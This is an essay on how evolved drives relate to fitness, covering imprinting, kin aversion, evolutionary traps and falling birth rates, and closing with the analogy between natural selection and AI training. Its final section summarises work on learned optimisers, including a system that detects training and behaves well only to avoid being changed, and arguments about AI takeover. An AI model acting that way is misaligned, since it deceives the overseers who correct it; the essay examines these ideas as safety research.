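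Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Many did better than any function that depended on fitness alone. The best one gave an agent −0.05 when it was both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and a positive reward when it had just eaten. It therefore penalised thirst by 0.04, although thirst did not directly reduce fitness. Every function that beat the fitness-based ones penalised thirst, but if the penalty was too large, the agents drank often and did not eat enough.

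An agent with the best reward function went back and forth between food and water. The reward function penalized thirst, which was worth avoiding in every environment, and the agent learned where the water was. In principle, the same learning method would eventually have found a good route even if the agent had been rewarded only for eating. The penalty for thirst helped because the agent's life was short, and it gave the agent a reason to drink long before it could have learned that drinking led to meals.

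The same approach produced something like curiosity. In another experiment, food was kept in closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps, so nothing the agent did then could increase its fitness. The best reward function still rewarded opening boxes. Agents that had spent the first half of their lives opening boxes could feed efficiently as soon as food appeared, while agents with a fitness-based reward had to start learning then.

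Singh and colleagues tested every candidate reward on their list and decided in advance that rewards could depend only on a few features, so their experiments do not show that evolution would find such rewards. Ackley and Littman (1992) had earlier used simulated evolution in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*. Each of their artificial creatures inherited two small neural networks. One evaluated the creature's present situation and stayed the same throughout its life, while the other chose its actions and changed whenever the first network's evaluation rose or fell. The only other feedback the creatures received from their surroundings was whether they survived and reproduced. Populations that combined learning with evolution were more likely to last to the end of the simulation than populations with only one of them.

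The network that judges situations corresponds roughly to an animal's drives. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, call such a mechanism a motivation system, with pain as an example, and argue that it has to evolve along with the behaviours it evaluates. *Strong Mitigation*, a later paper by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, treats a well-chosen inner reward as a way to make up for an agent's limited computing power. The agent is limited by poor information in the economists' models and by too little time or computation in the simulations, and in both cases it can leave more descendants by wanting something other than descendants.

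### How a chick learns what to follow

Although the simulated agents could sense their thirst directly, many drives concern things that are harder to specify in advance. A newly hatched chick must stay close to its own mother, but its genes cannot encode what she looks like. In imprinting, a young bird learns the features of an object it meets soon after hatching and then follows that object. Lorenz made the process famous with goslings that followed him instead of a goose.

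Chicks are predisposed to approach some objects over others, even when they have seen none of them before. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and their colleagues at Cambridge kept chicks in the dark after hatching and later let them approach either a stuffed jungle fowl, the wild relative of the domestic hen, or a red box. Chicks that had seen neither object came to prefer the fowl, as long as they had been able to move about for a while at the right age. The preference was crude. It depended mainly on something like a head and neck, and a stuffed duck or polecat attracted the chicks about as much as the fowl did. In 2005 Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues found that inexperienced chicks also preferred dots that traced the walk of a hen to dots that moved at random, but they liked the walk of a cat just as much.

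The Cambridge group found that damage to a small region of the forebrain stopped chicks from learning to prefer a box they had seen, but left their preference for the fowl intact. So the inborn bias is separate from learning. The bias makes a chick attend to things that look or move like an animal, and a learning process then stores the details of whatever it attends to. When a chick hatches under a broody hen, it nearly always attends to its mother.

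Neither part contains a description of the mother. But an imprinted chick remembers one particular hen, and uses that memory to tell her from others and stay near her. By the standards discussed earlier, the chick probably represents its mother, although its genes do not. Lorenz's term "innate schoolmarm" fits this case well, because selection determined what the chick will learn about, while experience supplies the content.

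### Growing up together and sexual interest

Learning can also produce aversions. Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene variant, so selection should favour avoiding sex with siblings. But people cannot perceive relatedness, just as they cannot perceive fitness. In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood later feel little sexual interest in each other, or even aversion. For most of human history, children who grew up together were usually siblings or other close kin.

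To test this idea, researchers have looked for unrelated children who grew up like siblings. On Israeli kibbutzim (collective settlements), small groups of children of similar age used to live together in children's houses. In 1971 the sociologist Joseph Shepher reported on 2,769 marriages of people from kibbutzim. Only 14 were between members of the same group, and none of those 14 couples had been together throughout their first six years.

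It is unclear how surprising the figure of 14 is. Suppose each person had eight possible partners in their own group. If people chose at random from 400 possible partners overall, 2% of marriages, or about 55, would be within a group. If they chose from 1,600, as young people who had left for military service might have, about 14 would be. Men also tended to marry younger women, who would have been in other groups. In 2009 Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai published interviews with 60 people who had grown up in such groups. Some remembered being strongly attracted to others in their group, and few described any aversion. The early separation of the 14 couples is therefore better evidence for Westermarck than their small number, though 14 couples is a small sample.

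Data from Taiwan are more convincing. Some families there used to adopt a young girl and raise her with the son she would later marry, which was called a minor marriage. In a major marriage, the bride and groom met as adults. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf reported in 1970 that 24% of 132 minor marriages had ended in divorce or separation, compared with 1% of 171 major marriages. Couples in minor marriages also had roughly 30% fewer children. In a later study of more than 14,000 women, he found the strongest effects when the girl had joined the family before the age of about three.

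Minor marriages were less prestigious, and families often treated adopted girls badly, so resentment or poor health could have caused some of the difference. Wolf replied that adopted girls who married someone else had roughly normal numbers of children. Age at adoption also mattered, which favours his explanation because low prestige affected all minor marriages. Most of the couples still had children, so growing up together seems to reduce sexual interest without eliminating it.

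In 2007 Debra Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides examined which cues people use to recognise siblings. They asked roughly 600 people how often they helped a sibling, whether they would donate a kidney to them, and how disgusting they found the idea of sex with them. An older child can see its mother caring for a newborn, which is good evidence that the baby is a sibling. Among people who had seen this, the number of years they had lived with the sibling made little difference to their answers. A younger child cannot have seen its older siblings as newborns, and younger children who had lived with an older sibling for longer reported more help and more disgust.

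These answers concern imagined acts, and people who lived together longer might differ in other ways. But a general effect of family closeness should not disappear when someone has seen a sibling as a newborn, so the pattern supports two separate cues. It also suggests that the brain combines them into a single estimate of kinship that affects both generosity and sexual interest. If so, people have an inner state that tracks relatedness fairly well, although it relies on two indirect cues and can respond to an adopted sibling as if to a genetic one.

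### What genes can specify

People also want and fear things that no newborn could recognise, such as prestige, money and death. In the 2022 essay *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that genes cannot directly attach feelings to such things. Each person learns the concept of death, and the brain stores it in connections that differ from person to person, so the genome cannot specify in advance which connections to link to fear. Turner concluded that genes specify fairly simple circuits and that most values develop through learning.

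Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, has described how such circuits could shape what a person learns to want. He divides the brain into a part that learns nearly everything from experience, including the cortex, and a largely innate part, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. The innate part has its own crude senses and might, for example, react with alarm to something small that scuttles. It then sends a signal that trains the learning part to predict the alarm from whatever the learning part was representing at the time. After a few encounters, the thought of a spider is frightening too, though no gene refers to that thought.

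Byrnes has applied this account to the rats that suddenly craved salt. In his view, a rat learns which lever goes with the salty taste, while innate circuits determine whether that taste is currently good or bad. Its genes need to specify only how the body registers sodium and the taste of salt. In imprinting, similarly, an innate bias directs a separate learning process. The account is least complete for social feelings such as envy or guilt, where nobody has established which innate signal could do the training.

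The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that Turner's position conflicts with the evidence that values are heritable. Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Twin studies often estimate it at between a third and a half for political and religious attitudes, and for many psychological traits it rises with age. He also argued that the genome never has to locate anything in a finished brain, because genes build slightly different brains and selection keeps those that work better, as it did with the eyes that let jumping spiders see predators behind them.

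Selection can favour brains that avoid death, as Turner accepts, but he asked how the favoured genes produce a fear of death in each new brain. Miller's answer to that question is incomplete. An eye develops in the same place in every spider, so genes can build it by a reliable sequence of steps, but a concept that people learn from conversation has no such fixed place. Selection would have to work through something more predictable, such as pain, heights or the sight of a large animal.

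Heritability does not settle the matter either. If people differ genetically in how strongly they react to threats or to other people's approval, they will learn somewhat different values from similar experiences, and twin studies will find those values heritable. Miller's evidence shows that genes influence values, which Turner did not deny. A trait that genes specify in everyone can also have a heritability near zero, since heritability concerns only differences between people. Symons had made this point about adaptations in general, on the grounds that consistent selection tends to use up the genetic variation in a trait.

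Turner's argument seems too strong if "inaccessible" means that genes cannot reliably produce a particular learned value. Genes can do so if the surroundings are predictable enough, as they usually are for a chick under a hen. The argument works better against a desire for descendants. A newborn's cry and face are present in every generation, so innate circuits can respond to them and train a parent to care for a particular child. But people usually don't see, hear or smell their great-grandchildren, so these circuits lack similar cues for training a desire to have them.

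## When drives and reproduction come apart

A drive serves fitness only while the cue it follows is correlated with fitness. If a change in the environment breaks this link, the animal keeps responding to the cue. Young sea turtles, for example, leave the nest at night and head for the light of the open horizon, which used to lead them to the sea. Buildings along the shore now give off light too, and turtles that crawl inland towards it are unlikely to survive (Robertson and Hutto, 2006, *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*).

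### What counts as a trap

In an evolutionary trap, an evolved preference leads an animal to a worse option because the environment has changed. When the choice is about where to live, biologists call it an ecological trap. Robertson and Hutto set three conditions for demonstrating one. The animals must prefer one habitat to another, or like both equally. Some reasonable measure of fitness, such as survival or number of young, must differ between the habitats. The animals that settle in the preferred or equally liked habitat must do worse than they would have done elsewhere. It is a severe trap if the animals prefer the worse habitat, and an equal-preference trap if they like both equally.

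Suppose 100 pairs of birds choose between two habitats by shrub density. A pair raises three surviving young in the good habitat and one in the poor one. Conservationists then plant shrubs in the poor habitat, which makes it more attractive to the birds but doesn't improve their chicks' survival.

| Shrubs in the poor habitat | Pairs in the poor habitat | Pairs in the good habitat | Surviving young |
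|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, before planting | 10 | 90 | 280 |
| As dense as in the good habitat | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Denser than in the good habitat | 90 | 10 | 120 |

The second row is an equal-preference trap and the third is a severe trap. If the population needs two surviving young per pair to hold its numbers, it grows before the planting, stays level in the second case and shrinks by 40% a generation in the third, although the birds follow the same rule in all three. A trap can also arise without any change in the cue. If foresters sprayed half of the good habitat with insecticide and each pair there then raised only one chick, the birds would still settle equally in both halves and raise 200 young in total.

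The preference condition is the hardest to meet, because finding many animals in a place does not show that they prefer it. If the good habitat had room for only ten of 100 pairs, the other 90 would end up in the poor one whatever they preferred. Robertson and Hutto suggest better evidence, such as which habitat migrating birds occupy first in spring, or which one the dominant animals hold. By this standard, chestnut-collared longspurs, a North American grassland bird, were in an equal-preference trap. They settled in fields of an introduced plant as early as in native grassland, but raised fewer young in those fields.

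### Bottles and asphalt

In Western Australia, the males of a large brown jewel beetle fly in search of females, which cannot fly. Gwynne and Rentz (1983) reported in *Beetles on the Bottle* that males were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. According to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), they found males on three bottles, then placed four bottles on open ground. Two had attracted beetles within half an hour. In all, six males mounted the bottles, and each stayed until the researchers removed it. One male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

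Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the colour of the glass and the light reflected from small bumps on it attracted the males, since the beetles' pitted wing cases reflect light in a similar way. Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, report that the manufacturer later removed the bumps and that this ended the trap. The bumps therefore seem to have mattered, although nobody planned the redesign as an experiment. Robertson and Blumstein also say that males ignored fertile females nearby, but the four-bottle test can't establish this because it offered no females as an alternative. The evidence that males preferred the bottles is therefore weaker than Robertson and Hutto ask for, even though this is the best-known example of an evolutionary trap.

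Robertson and Hutto consider the evidence from mayflies much stronger. Mayflies mate in swarms, and the females lay their eggs on water. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, studied roads near mountain streams where females were laying on asphalt instead. Light reflected from water is horizontally polarised, meaning its waves vibrate mostly in the horizontal plane. Human eyes hardly register this, but mayflies use it to find water. Smooth, dark asphalt polarises light in the same way, and can do so more strongly and evenly than a stream. Given a choice of surfaces, the mayflies favoured shiny black plastic, which also polarises light strongly. All the eggs laid on a road die, so Robertson and Hutto class asphalt as a severe trap and a supernormal stimulus.

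Solar panels attract egg-laying insects for the same reason. According to Robertson and Blumstein, a grid of white lines, which do not polarise light, stops the insects from laying on the panels. This remedy also tests the explanation, because the panels remain smooth, hard and waterless. Those properties therefore neither attracted the insects nor kept them away.

### The cuckoo's begging call

Reed warblers often raise a common cuckoo that has pushed their own eggs out of the nest, even though it grows to several times their weight. They feed it because it is in the nest, but that does not explain why they bring it so much food. In 1998 Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble reported that one cuckoo chick got about as much food as four reed warbler chicks. To test whether its size was the reason, they put a single blackbird or song thrush chick of about the same size in warblers'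 nests. The warblers brought it less food than they brought a cuckoo. They brought it more when a loudspeaker beside the nest played the begging calls of a cuckoo, which calls so fast that it sounds like several hungry chicks. Recordings of a whole brood of reed warblers had the same effect.

The hosts of another species, Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, respond to a visual cue. The chick raises a wing to show a patch of bare yellow skin, which resembles another open mouth. Keita Tanaka and Keisuke Ueda found in 2005 that hosts brought less food after the patches were dyed dark. Hosts sometimes tried to put food into the patch.

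Hosts have not learned what their own chicks look like, which seems strange because many of them recognise and throw out odd eggs. Arnon Lotem offered an explanation in 1993. If a bird learned from its first brood and the only chick in the nest was a cuckoo, it would learn to accept cuckoos and would reject its own chicks every year afterwards. Eggs are safer to learn from, because the host's own eggs are there beside the cuckoo's. On this argument, learning can be worse than a fixed response, but recognition is still possible. Naomi Langmore and colleagues reported in 2003 that superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandon about 40% of the chicks of one cuckoo species.

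Calling this an evolutionary trap is slightly inaccurate where cuckoos and their hosts have evolved together for a long time. Robertson and Hutto count brood parasitism among the sudden changes that can create a trap, which fits hosts that a cuckoo has only recently begun to use. In older cases, the begging chicks in most nests are still the host's own, and the cuckoo exploits the host's response to begging in the rest.

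### How common traps are and how populations escape

In 2006 Robertson and Hutto found 45 papers presented or cited as evidence of an ecological trap. Only eight had measured preference adequately, and only five met all three conditions. Robertson and Blumstein later found 594 papers and kept 43 that clearly demonstrated a trap in species with a known conservation status. About half of the 100 species in those papers were threatened, compared with 12% of birds and 20% of mammals overall. Traps may have caused some of these declines, but Robertson and Blumstein acknowledge that researchers may simply have studied rare species more closely.

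These reviews show that traps occur in many kinds of animals, but they don't show how often, because researchers usually look for a trap where they already suspect one. Robertson and Chalfoun (2016), in *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation*, call traps increasingly common but say that biologists don't understand well the senses and mental processes behind them.

An animal might escape a trap by learning. A fish that takes a piece of plastic into its mouth can still spit it out. *Can Fish Escape the Evolutionary Trap Induced by Microplastics?* (2025) describes several steps between noticing a particle and swallowing it. At each step, a fish may misread a cue or change its behaviour. But *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that some traps give an animal only one chance to respond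 in its life. A mayfly that lays its eggs on asphalt, for example, dies before it can try another site. Even where animals could learn, selection does not necessarily favour learning, according to the review *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*. Lotem's warblers are an example.

Otherwise the population has to evolve to escape the trap, and the severe trap in the table can show how close it may come to extinction first. Suppose that there are 10,000 pairs, of which ten choose the good habitat whatever the shrubs look like, and that chicks choose as their parents did. Each generation, the number of pairs that avoid the trap is multiplied by 1.5 and the number of other pairs by 0.6. After eight generations, about 256 pairs avoid the trap and 168 do not, so the population has fallen to about 4% of its original size. It then recovers. If it had started with 500 pairs, it might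 well have contained none that avoided the trap.

According to *Trapped by habitat choice*, which reports an evolutionary experiment, a trap is more stable when genes fix the preference directly than when animals prefer the kind of habitat they grew up in, because a few of the latter end up in the better habitat by mistake and their offspring then prefer it. A mathematical model in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* suggests that extinction is more likely when an existing habitat deteriorates than when a new, worse one appears beside it.

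Fast evolution does not always protect a population from extinction. *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) describes a Nevada population of Edith's checkerspot butterfly that used to lay its eggs on a small native plant. Cattle ranching brought in a European weed, ribwort plantain, on which the butterflies did better. *Butterflies fall off anthropogenic adaptive peak and meet their doom* (Singer, 2011) puts the heritability of the egg-laying preference at around 0.9, so selection could change it quickly. The butterflies came to depend entirely on the weed. Preferring it had been an improvement in every generation until the last few, but when ranching ended in 2005, the butterflies could no longer use it, and the population soon died out (UT News, *Rapid Evolution Fails to Save Butterflies from Extinction*). Butterflies that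 fed on the native plant recolonised the site in 2013 and 2014.

### Sweet taste

Researchers who study people usually speak of evolutionary mismatch instead of traps. *Evolution of the polycrisis* argues that this difference in terms has discouraged them from asking which cues keep people in a trap, and gives the overconsumption of sugar as an example. Newborn babies like sweet tastes. For most of human history, sweetness signaled ripe fruit or honey, which provided energy when food was often short. It now also comes from soft drinks and from sweeteners that provide almost no energy.

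Sweetness is only one of the cues that draw animals to sugar. In 2020 Hwei-Ee Tan, Charles Zuker and colleagues gave mice a choice between sugar and an artificial sweetener. The mice drank similar amounts of both at first, but within two days they drank almost only sugar. Mice that could not taste sweetness also came to prefer sugar, and the researchers traced this preference to a signal from the gut to the brain. An artificial sweetener therefore provides the sweet taste without the gut signal, while a soft drink with real sugar provides both.

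It is less certain that a liking for sugar now lowers fitness. Britain ended sugar rationing in 1953, and average consumption roughly doubled. Tadeja Gračner and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who had spent their time in the womb and early childhood under rationing had about a 35% lower risk of type 2 diabetes than those conceived after it ended. This is good evidence of harm to health, but most of those who developed diabetes did so after the usual age for having children, so the disease may have had little effect on how many they had. Robertson and Hutto's conditions require a loss of fitness, and poor health is only indirect evidence of that.

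### Sex, children and care

Contraception is the most familiar human example, and some writers on AI use it as a premise about what trained systems will want. In the simplest account, selection gave people a desire for sex, sex led to children, and contraception then let people have sex without having children. This leaves out at least two other desires, since many people want to have children and many want to look after existing children, including other people's.

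The desire for sex, the desire for a child and the care of a child can occur separately. Couples using contraception want sex without a child, while couples in fertility treatment want a child they have not been able to conceive through sex. Adoptive parents care for a child who did not inherit their genes. The desire for sex still leads to many pregnancies, since Jonathan Bearak and colleagues estimated in 2020 that nearly half of all pregnancies worldwide are unintended. But a human baby needs years of care, so our ancestors could never have left descendants through a desire for sex alone.

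People also limited births long before modern contraception, and some killed or abandoned newborns they could not raise. Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy reported in 1984 that 54 of 141 births they recorded among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, ended in infanticide, often when the mother had no settled partner. That rate is extreme, but anthropologists have described infanticide in many foraging societies, where parents had to carry small children from camp to camp.

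Births can be widely spaced without anyone intending it. Among the !Kung, foragers in the Kalahari, women had children about four years apart. In 1980, Melvin Konner and Carol Worthman found that the mothers nursed several times an hour, and suggested that this suppressed the hormones needed for ovulation. If so, a mother who fed a crying baby was also delaying her next birth, whether or not she knew it.

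In richer countries, too, families shrank before the pill. American women had about seven children on average in 1800 and a little over two in the 1930s, before the pill became available in 1960. Couples in the 1930s relied on withdrawal, abstinence, condoms and abortion.

### Do small families pay off later?

Having few children need not reduce fitness. The ornithologist David Lack argued in the 1940s that birds lay the number of eggs from which they can raise the most young, which is often fewer than they could lay. Some researchers have suggested that modern parents do something similar over a longer period. If two children with a good education and an inheritance end up with more descendants than four poorer ones, a small family is the better strategy. That would require each of the two to have more than twice as many children as each of the four.

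Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested the idea in 2012 using records of about 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants up to 2009. Descendants of people with few children did better at school, were more likely to go to university and earned more. The advantage was greatest in families that were already well off. But these descendants did not have more children, so people with small families ended up with fewer descendants. Hillard Kaplan and colleagues, who studied some 7,000 men in Albuquerque, also reported in 1995 that small families led to better-educated children but not to more grandchildren.

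Researchers could not assign family sizes at random in these studies. Parents who wanted many children may have passed on that wish as well as their genes, which would make large families look more successful than they otherwise would. James Boone and Karen Kessler also suggested in 1999 that high status helps families leave descendants mainly during rare disasters, when the poor die in greater numbers. Sweden had no such disaster in the period, so the records cannot rule this out. Still, something would have to close the gap in descendants, and it had not begun to narrow in four generations.

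Fertility has since fallen further in many countries. The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at current birth rates. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population stable where few children die. The United Nations estimated the world rate at 2.25 for 2024, down from about 3.3 in 1990. In 2024 the rate was about 1.6 in the United States, 1.4 in Sweden and 0.75 in South Korea.

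### Mismatch, trade-off or culture

On the mismatch reading, people still pursue what used to lead to children, such as sex and status, but doing so no longer has the same result. A survey of men in Quebec, published by Daniel Pérusse in 1993, gives some support to this. Men of higher status did not have more children, but he calculated from their reports of their sex lives that they would have without contraception. The pattern is not universal, since Martin Kolk found in 2022 that Swedish men with higher lifetime incomes did have more children. Contraception also cannot be the whole explanation if births had already fallen so far before the pill, because couples had to want fewer children before they would take the trouble to avoid them.

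On another reading, people are still making an evolved trade-off between the number of children they have and what they can do for each one. Foraging parents with a child to carry and salaried parents with school fees to pay may be weighing much the same things. This fits the Swedish finding that children from smaller families are more successful. The evidence is compatible with an evolved tendency to have fewer children when each one needs more from its parents, but it counts against the claim that this tendency still maximises descendants. If parents respond to their children's prospects, and better prospects no longer lead to more grandchildren, the trade-off is itself a case of mismatch.

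Cultural change explains the timing better than either. Globo, a Brazilian television network, spread gradually across the country from the 1960s, and most of the women in its soap operas had one child or none. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea compared areas that received the signal at different times, and reported in 2012 that women's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about 5% after it arrived. Genes cannot have changed that quickly, and the broadcasts did not make children more expensive. People can pick up an idea about family size from neighbours, teachers or television, so it can spread even if those who hold it have fewer descendants. Its influence still depends on people caring about something, such as the respect of others or a good life for their children.

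A combination of the three therefore seems most likely. The concerns are old, culture has changed what people think satisfies them, and in Sweden, at least, the result was fewer descendants. Some people may also have fewer children than they would prefer. In a 2023 Gallup poll, Americans thought the ideal family had 2.7 children on average, about one more than women were having. An ideal for families in general is not a personal plan, but the gap suggests that housing, money or the lack of a partner may hold some people back. They would resemble the birds that settled in the poor habitat because the good one was full.

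### From the cue to the goal

A cue can occur without the benefit that usually accompanies it, as when an experimenter shines a lamp on Wright's plankton. Mayflies follow polarised light whether or not there is any water, so they lay eggs on asphalt and avoid panels with white lines.

The claim that the insect wants polarised light, or that the beetle's goal is a brown, bumpy surface, would need further evidence. The beetle might have an inner state that stands for a female, which the bottle triggers wrongly. The state might instead stand for anything brown and bumpy, so that the beetle is making no mistake. Or the beetle might have no state that stands for a goal, and the surface may simply trigger the next movement in a chain, as a swollen belly does for a stickleback. On all three accounts, the male will mount the bottle and will stop when the manufacturer removes the bumps. Telling them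 apart would require a different kind of test, such as checking whether a male changes his behaviour after learning its consequences.

People often pass such tests easily. A couple who use contraception know that sex can lead to a child, and they act to prevent that. They change methods if one fails, and stop when they want to conceive. So they represent the outcome that, according to the simple story, their drives no longer track. The beetle may be mistaking one thing for another, but the couple are not. Still, an observer who knew only that they had no children could not tell whether they had been avoiding conception or trying for years to conceive.

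## The argument from evolution to trained AI systems

Several writers on AI risk treat contraception as a precedent. Selection favoured people who left descendants, but many of those descendants now use their intelligence for other ends. An AI system might likewise come to pursue something other than what its developers trained it for. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection optimised human beings for fitness.
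2. Human beings do not aim at fitness.
3. Training an AI system resembles natural selection in the relevant respects.
4. So a trained system need not aim at its training objective.

People who use the argument usually want to draw the stronger conclusion that a powerful system probably will aim at something else and that this would be disastrous. Critics have disputed all three premises and the step to the stronger conclusion.

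### Main statements of the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the biological half of the argument in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), which compares evolved traits with tools. A toaster doesn't redesign itself when someone tries to push a whole loaf into it, and the human taste for sugar likewise persists in a world full of chocolate. A screwdriver's purpose exists only in the minds of the people who design or use it, and a child who finds one may use it as a chisel. Unlike the screwdriver, the taste for sugar never had a designer with a purpose in mind.

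Evan Hubinger and four colleagues applied the comparison to machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on a criterion it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search through options. If training produces an optimiser, they call it a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser. Programmers directly control only the training objective, and the mesa-optimiser's criterion may differ from it. On this account, most organisms simply follow rules that selection favoured. Humans also make plans, but rarely with the aim of spreading their genes.

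Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that developers train to remove dust from rooms. If the robot's own criterion is the amount of dust in its bag, it will clean well during training, but in a room with a potted plant it may vacuum up the soil. They also describe a learned optimiser that detects it is in training and behaves well only to avoid being changed. This possibility has no close parallel in animals, since a hen cannot conceal her motives until natural selection is over.

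A system can depart from its training objective without being a learned optimiser. The male beetles that mounted beer bottles probably weren't comparing plans. But a system that searches can find means that never came up in training, so a mismatch between its search criterion and the training objective could have much larger effects than a misplaced reflex.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, brought the argument to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think that anyone who builds superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. The fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", begins with the human taste for energy-rich food. An outside observer who knew about this taste might have predicted that people would prize bear fat with honey and salt. Instead,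 people eat ice cream and sweeten drinks with sucralose, which provides no energy. Similarly, an imaginary chatbot trained to delight users might come to prefer artificial conversation partners to real people.

In the book's online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to natural selection rather than to engineers. Developers adjust a system until it behaves as they want, without knowing which internal structures produce the behaviour. The third premise depends largely on this comparison.

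### Whether selection optimised people for fitness

Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI and psychology, argued in 2023 that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the goal of selection. The favoured traits also keep changing. For example, the best colour for peppered moths changed with the amount of soot on the trees.

Sotala illustrated the point with a breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a gene variant for paleness, 48 carry one copy and 16 carry none. The breeder allows all the moths with two copies to breed, three-quarters of those with one, and half of those with none. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the 120 copies of the pale variant become 5,400, so its fitness is 45. The 80 copies of the dark variant become 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The pale variant's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. The breeder was aiming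 for pale moths, and it would be strange to say he was aiming for fitness. Sotala pointed out that the calculation would be the same if birds had done the selecting.

The AI researcher Leo Gao objected that cause and effect work differently in the two cases. The breeder's choice of colour determines which moths reproduce, whereas in the wild a colour spreads because moths that have it survive and reproduce. The favoured colour changes with the bark, but selection always depends on survival and reproduction. Similarly, a program learning to play Go may earn rewards for a tactic only until its opponents learn to counter it, but the criterion is always winning. This seems a good answer to the argument from changing traits.

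Sotala drew a more hopeful lesson from his account. Selection favoured people who cared about their children, and people still care about their children. Simplicia, the optimist in Zack Davis's 2024 fictional dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, makes a similar argument. She observes that nobody describes a dairy farmer as breeding cows for fitness, and argues that if selection "trained" humans to find mates, gather food, make allies and avoid disease, they learned roughly what it trained them to do.

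One can choose such a description after seeing the result. By the same reasoning, selection trained male jewel beetles to mount anything brown and bumpy, so their mounting of bottles would count as a success. A more useful approach, from dynomight's *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, is to judge separately how well evolution divided fitness into simpler goals and how well it fitted people to those goals. Evolution may have succeeded at the second task in getting people to care for children, even where doing so no longer produces the most descendants. An AI developer could fail at either task, by rewarding the wrong thing or by rewarding the right thing and getting a system that pursues something else.

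The first premise also does not require evolution to have an aim, because variants that left more copies became more common whether or not anything wanted them to. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with the AI writer Jacob Cannell, someone writing as TekhneMakre accepts that it makes little sense to give evolution a utility function. TekhneMakre still holds that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce a system that tries to do another, and the argument needs only this weaker claim.

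### Whether people are a success by evolution's measure

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Cannell argued that human evolution was a success. There are about eight billion people and perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees, so humans outnumber a typical great ape species by more than 10,000 to one. He added that if intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of species that had died out this way. But the lack of such ruins is weak evidence, since as far as anyone knows only one lineage has developed advanced technology.

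TekhneMakre replied by imagining a gene whose carriers have slightly more young than other members of the species, although each copy slightly lowers everyone's reproduction. The gene spreads even though the population shrinks, much as trees replaced the more productive bushes. Selection within a species therefore depends on relative success, and a large population is not evidence that its members pursue relative success. Cannell answered that the exact measure doesn't matter, because humans have done well on any reasonable one.

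Domestic hens are a problem for that answer. There are more than 20 billion chickens, mostly because people want eggs and meat, and a hen's drives explain little of this success. Humans became numerous through farming, medicine and other technology, which they developed for many reasons. TekhneMakre argues that such success may be a temporary side effect, because people who want other things also need food, health and power. To find out what people want for its own sake, we would have to see what they do when they no longer need these things as means.

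Cannell's distinction between individuals and populations is more useful. Many animals leave no young, even in thriving species, so he thinks it unsurprising that some people are indifferent to having children. Similarly, a population of AI systems could serve human interests on average even if many of its members served them badly. He accepts that this comparison fails if a single system takes over the world, which would be like one medieval person suddenly acquiring magical powers. He puts the chance that humans would still do well by evolution's measure if a person did acquire such powers at 50 to 90%, and acknowledges that these would be frightening odds for AI.

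Sotala also points out that people limited births long before modern contraception, so its arrival was a less dramatic change than the simple story suggests. In January 2026 another critic went further and described humans as partly aligned with evolution, meaning that their aims partly agree with what selection favours, since most people want there to be future people like themselves. The critic also objected that some versions of the argument treat the goal of genes as making copies of a molecule. If that were the goal, organisms could improve their fitness by packing spare DNA into their cells. Selection favours heritable traits that recur in new organisms, and DNA happens to carry them.

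The point about molecules is right, but wanting people like oneself to exist is different from aiming at fitness. A person can hope that humanity flourishes without hoping that their own gene variants displace other people's.

Soares had already replied to the general objection in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He imagined an offer to replace someone's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculation that would serve their genes better. He also asked whether parents would mind if their children exchanged their biological bodies for silicon ones, and whether anyone would agree to die so that their atoms could become a machine for spreading their genes. Most people would presumably refuse to give up their enjoyment of scenery or their lives, and would still love children who had no genomes. The silicon example is the weakest, because the children might still resemble their parents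 and pass on their traits. But the examples show that caring about children differs from maximising fitness.

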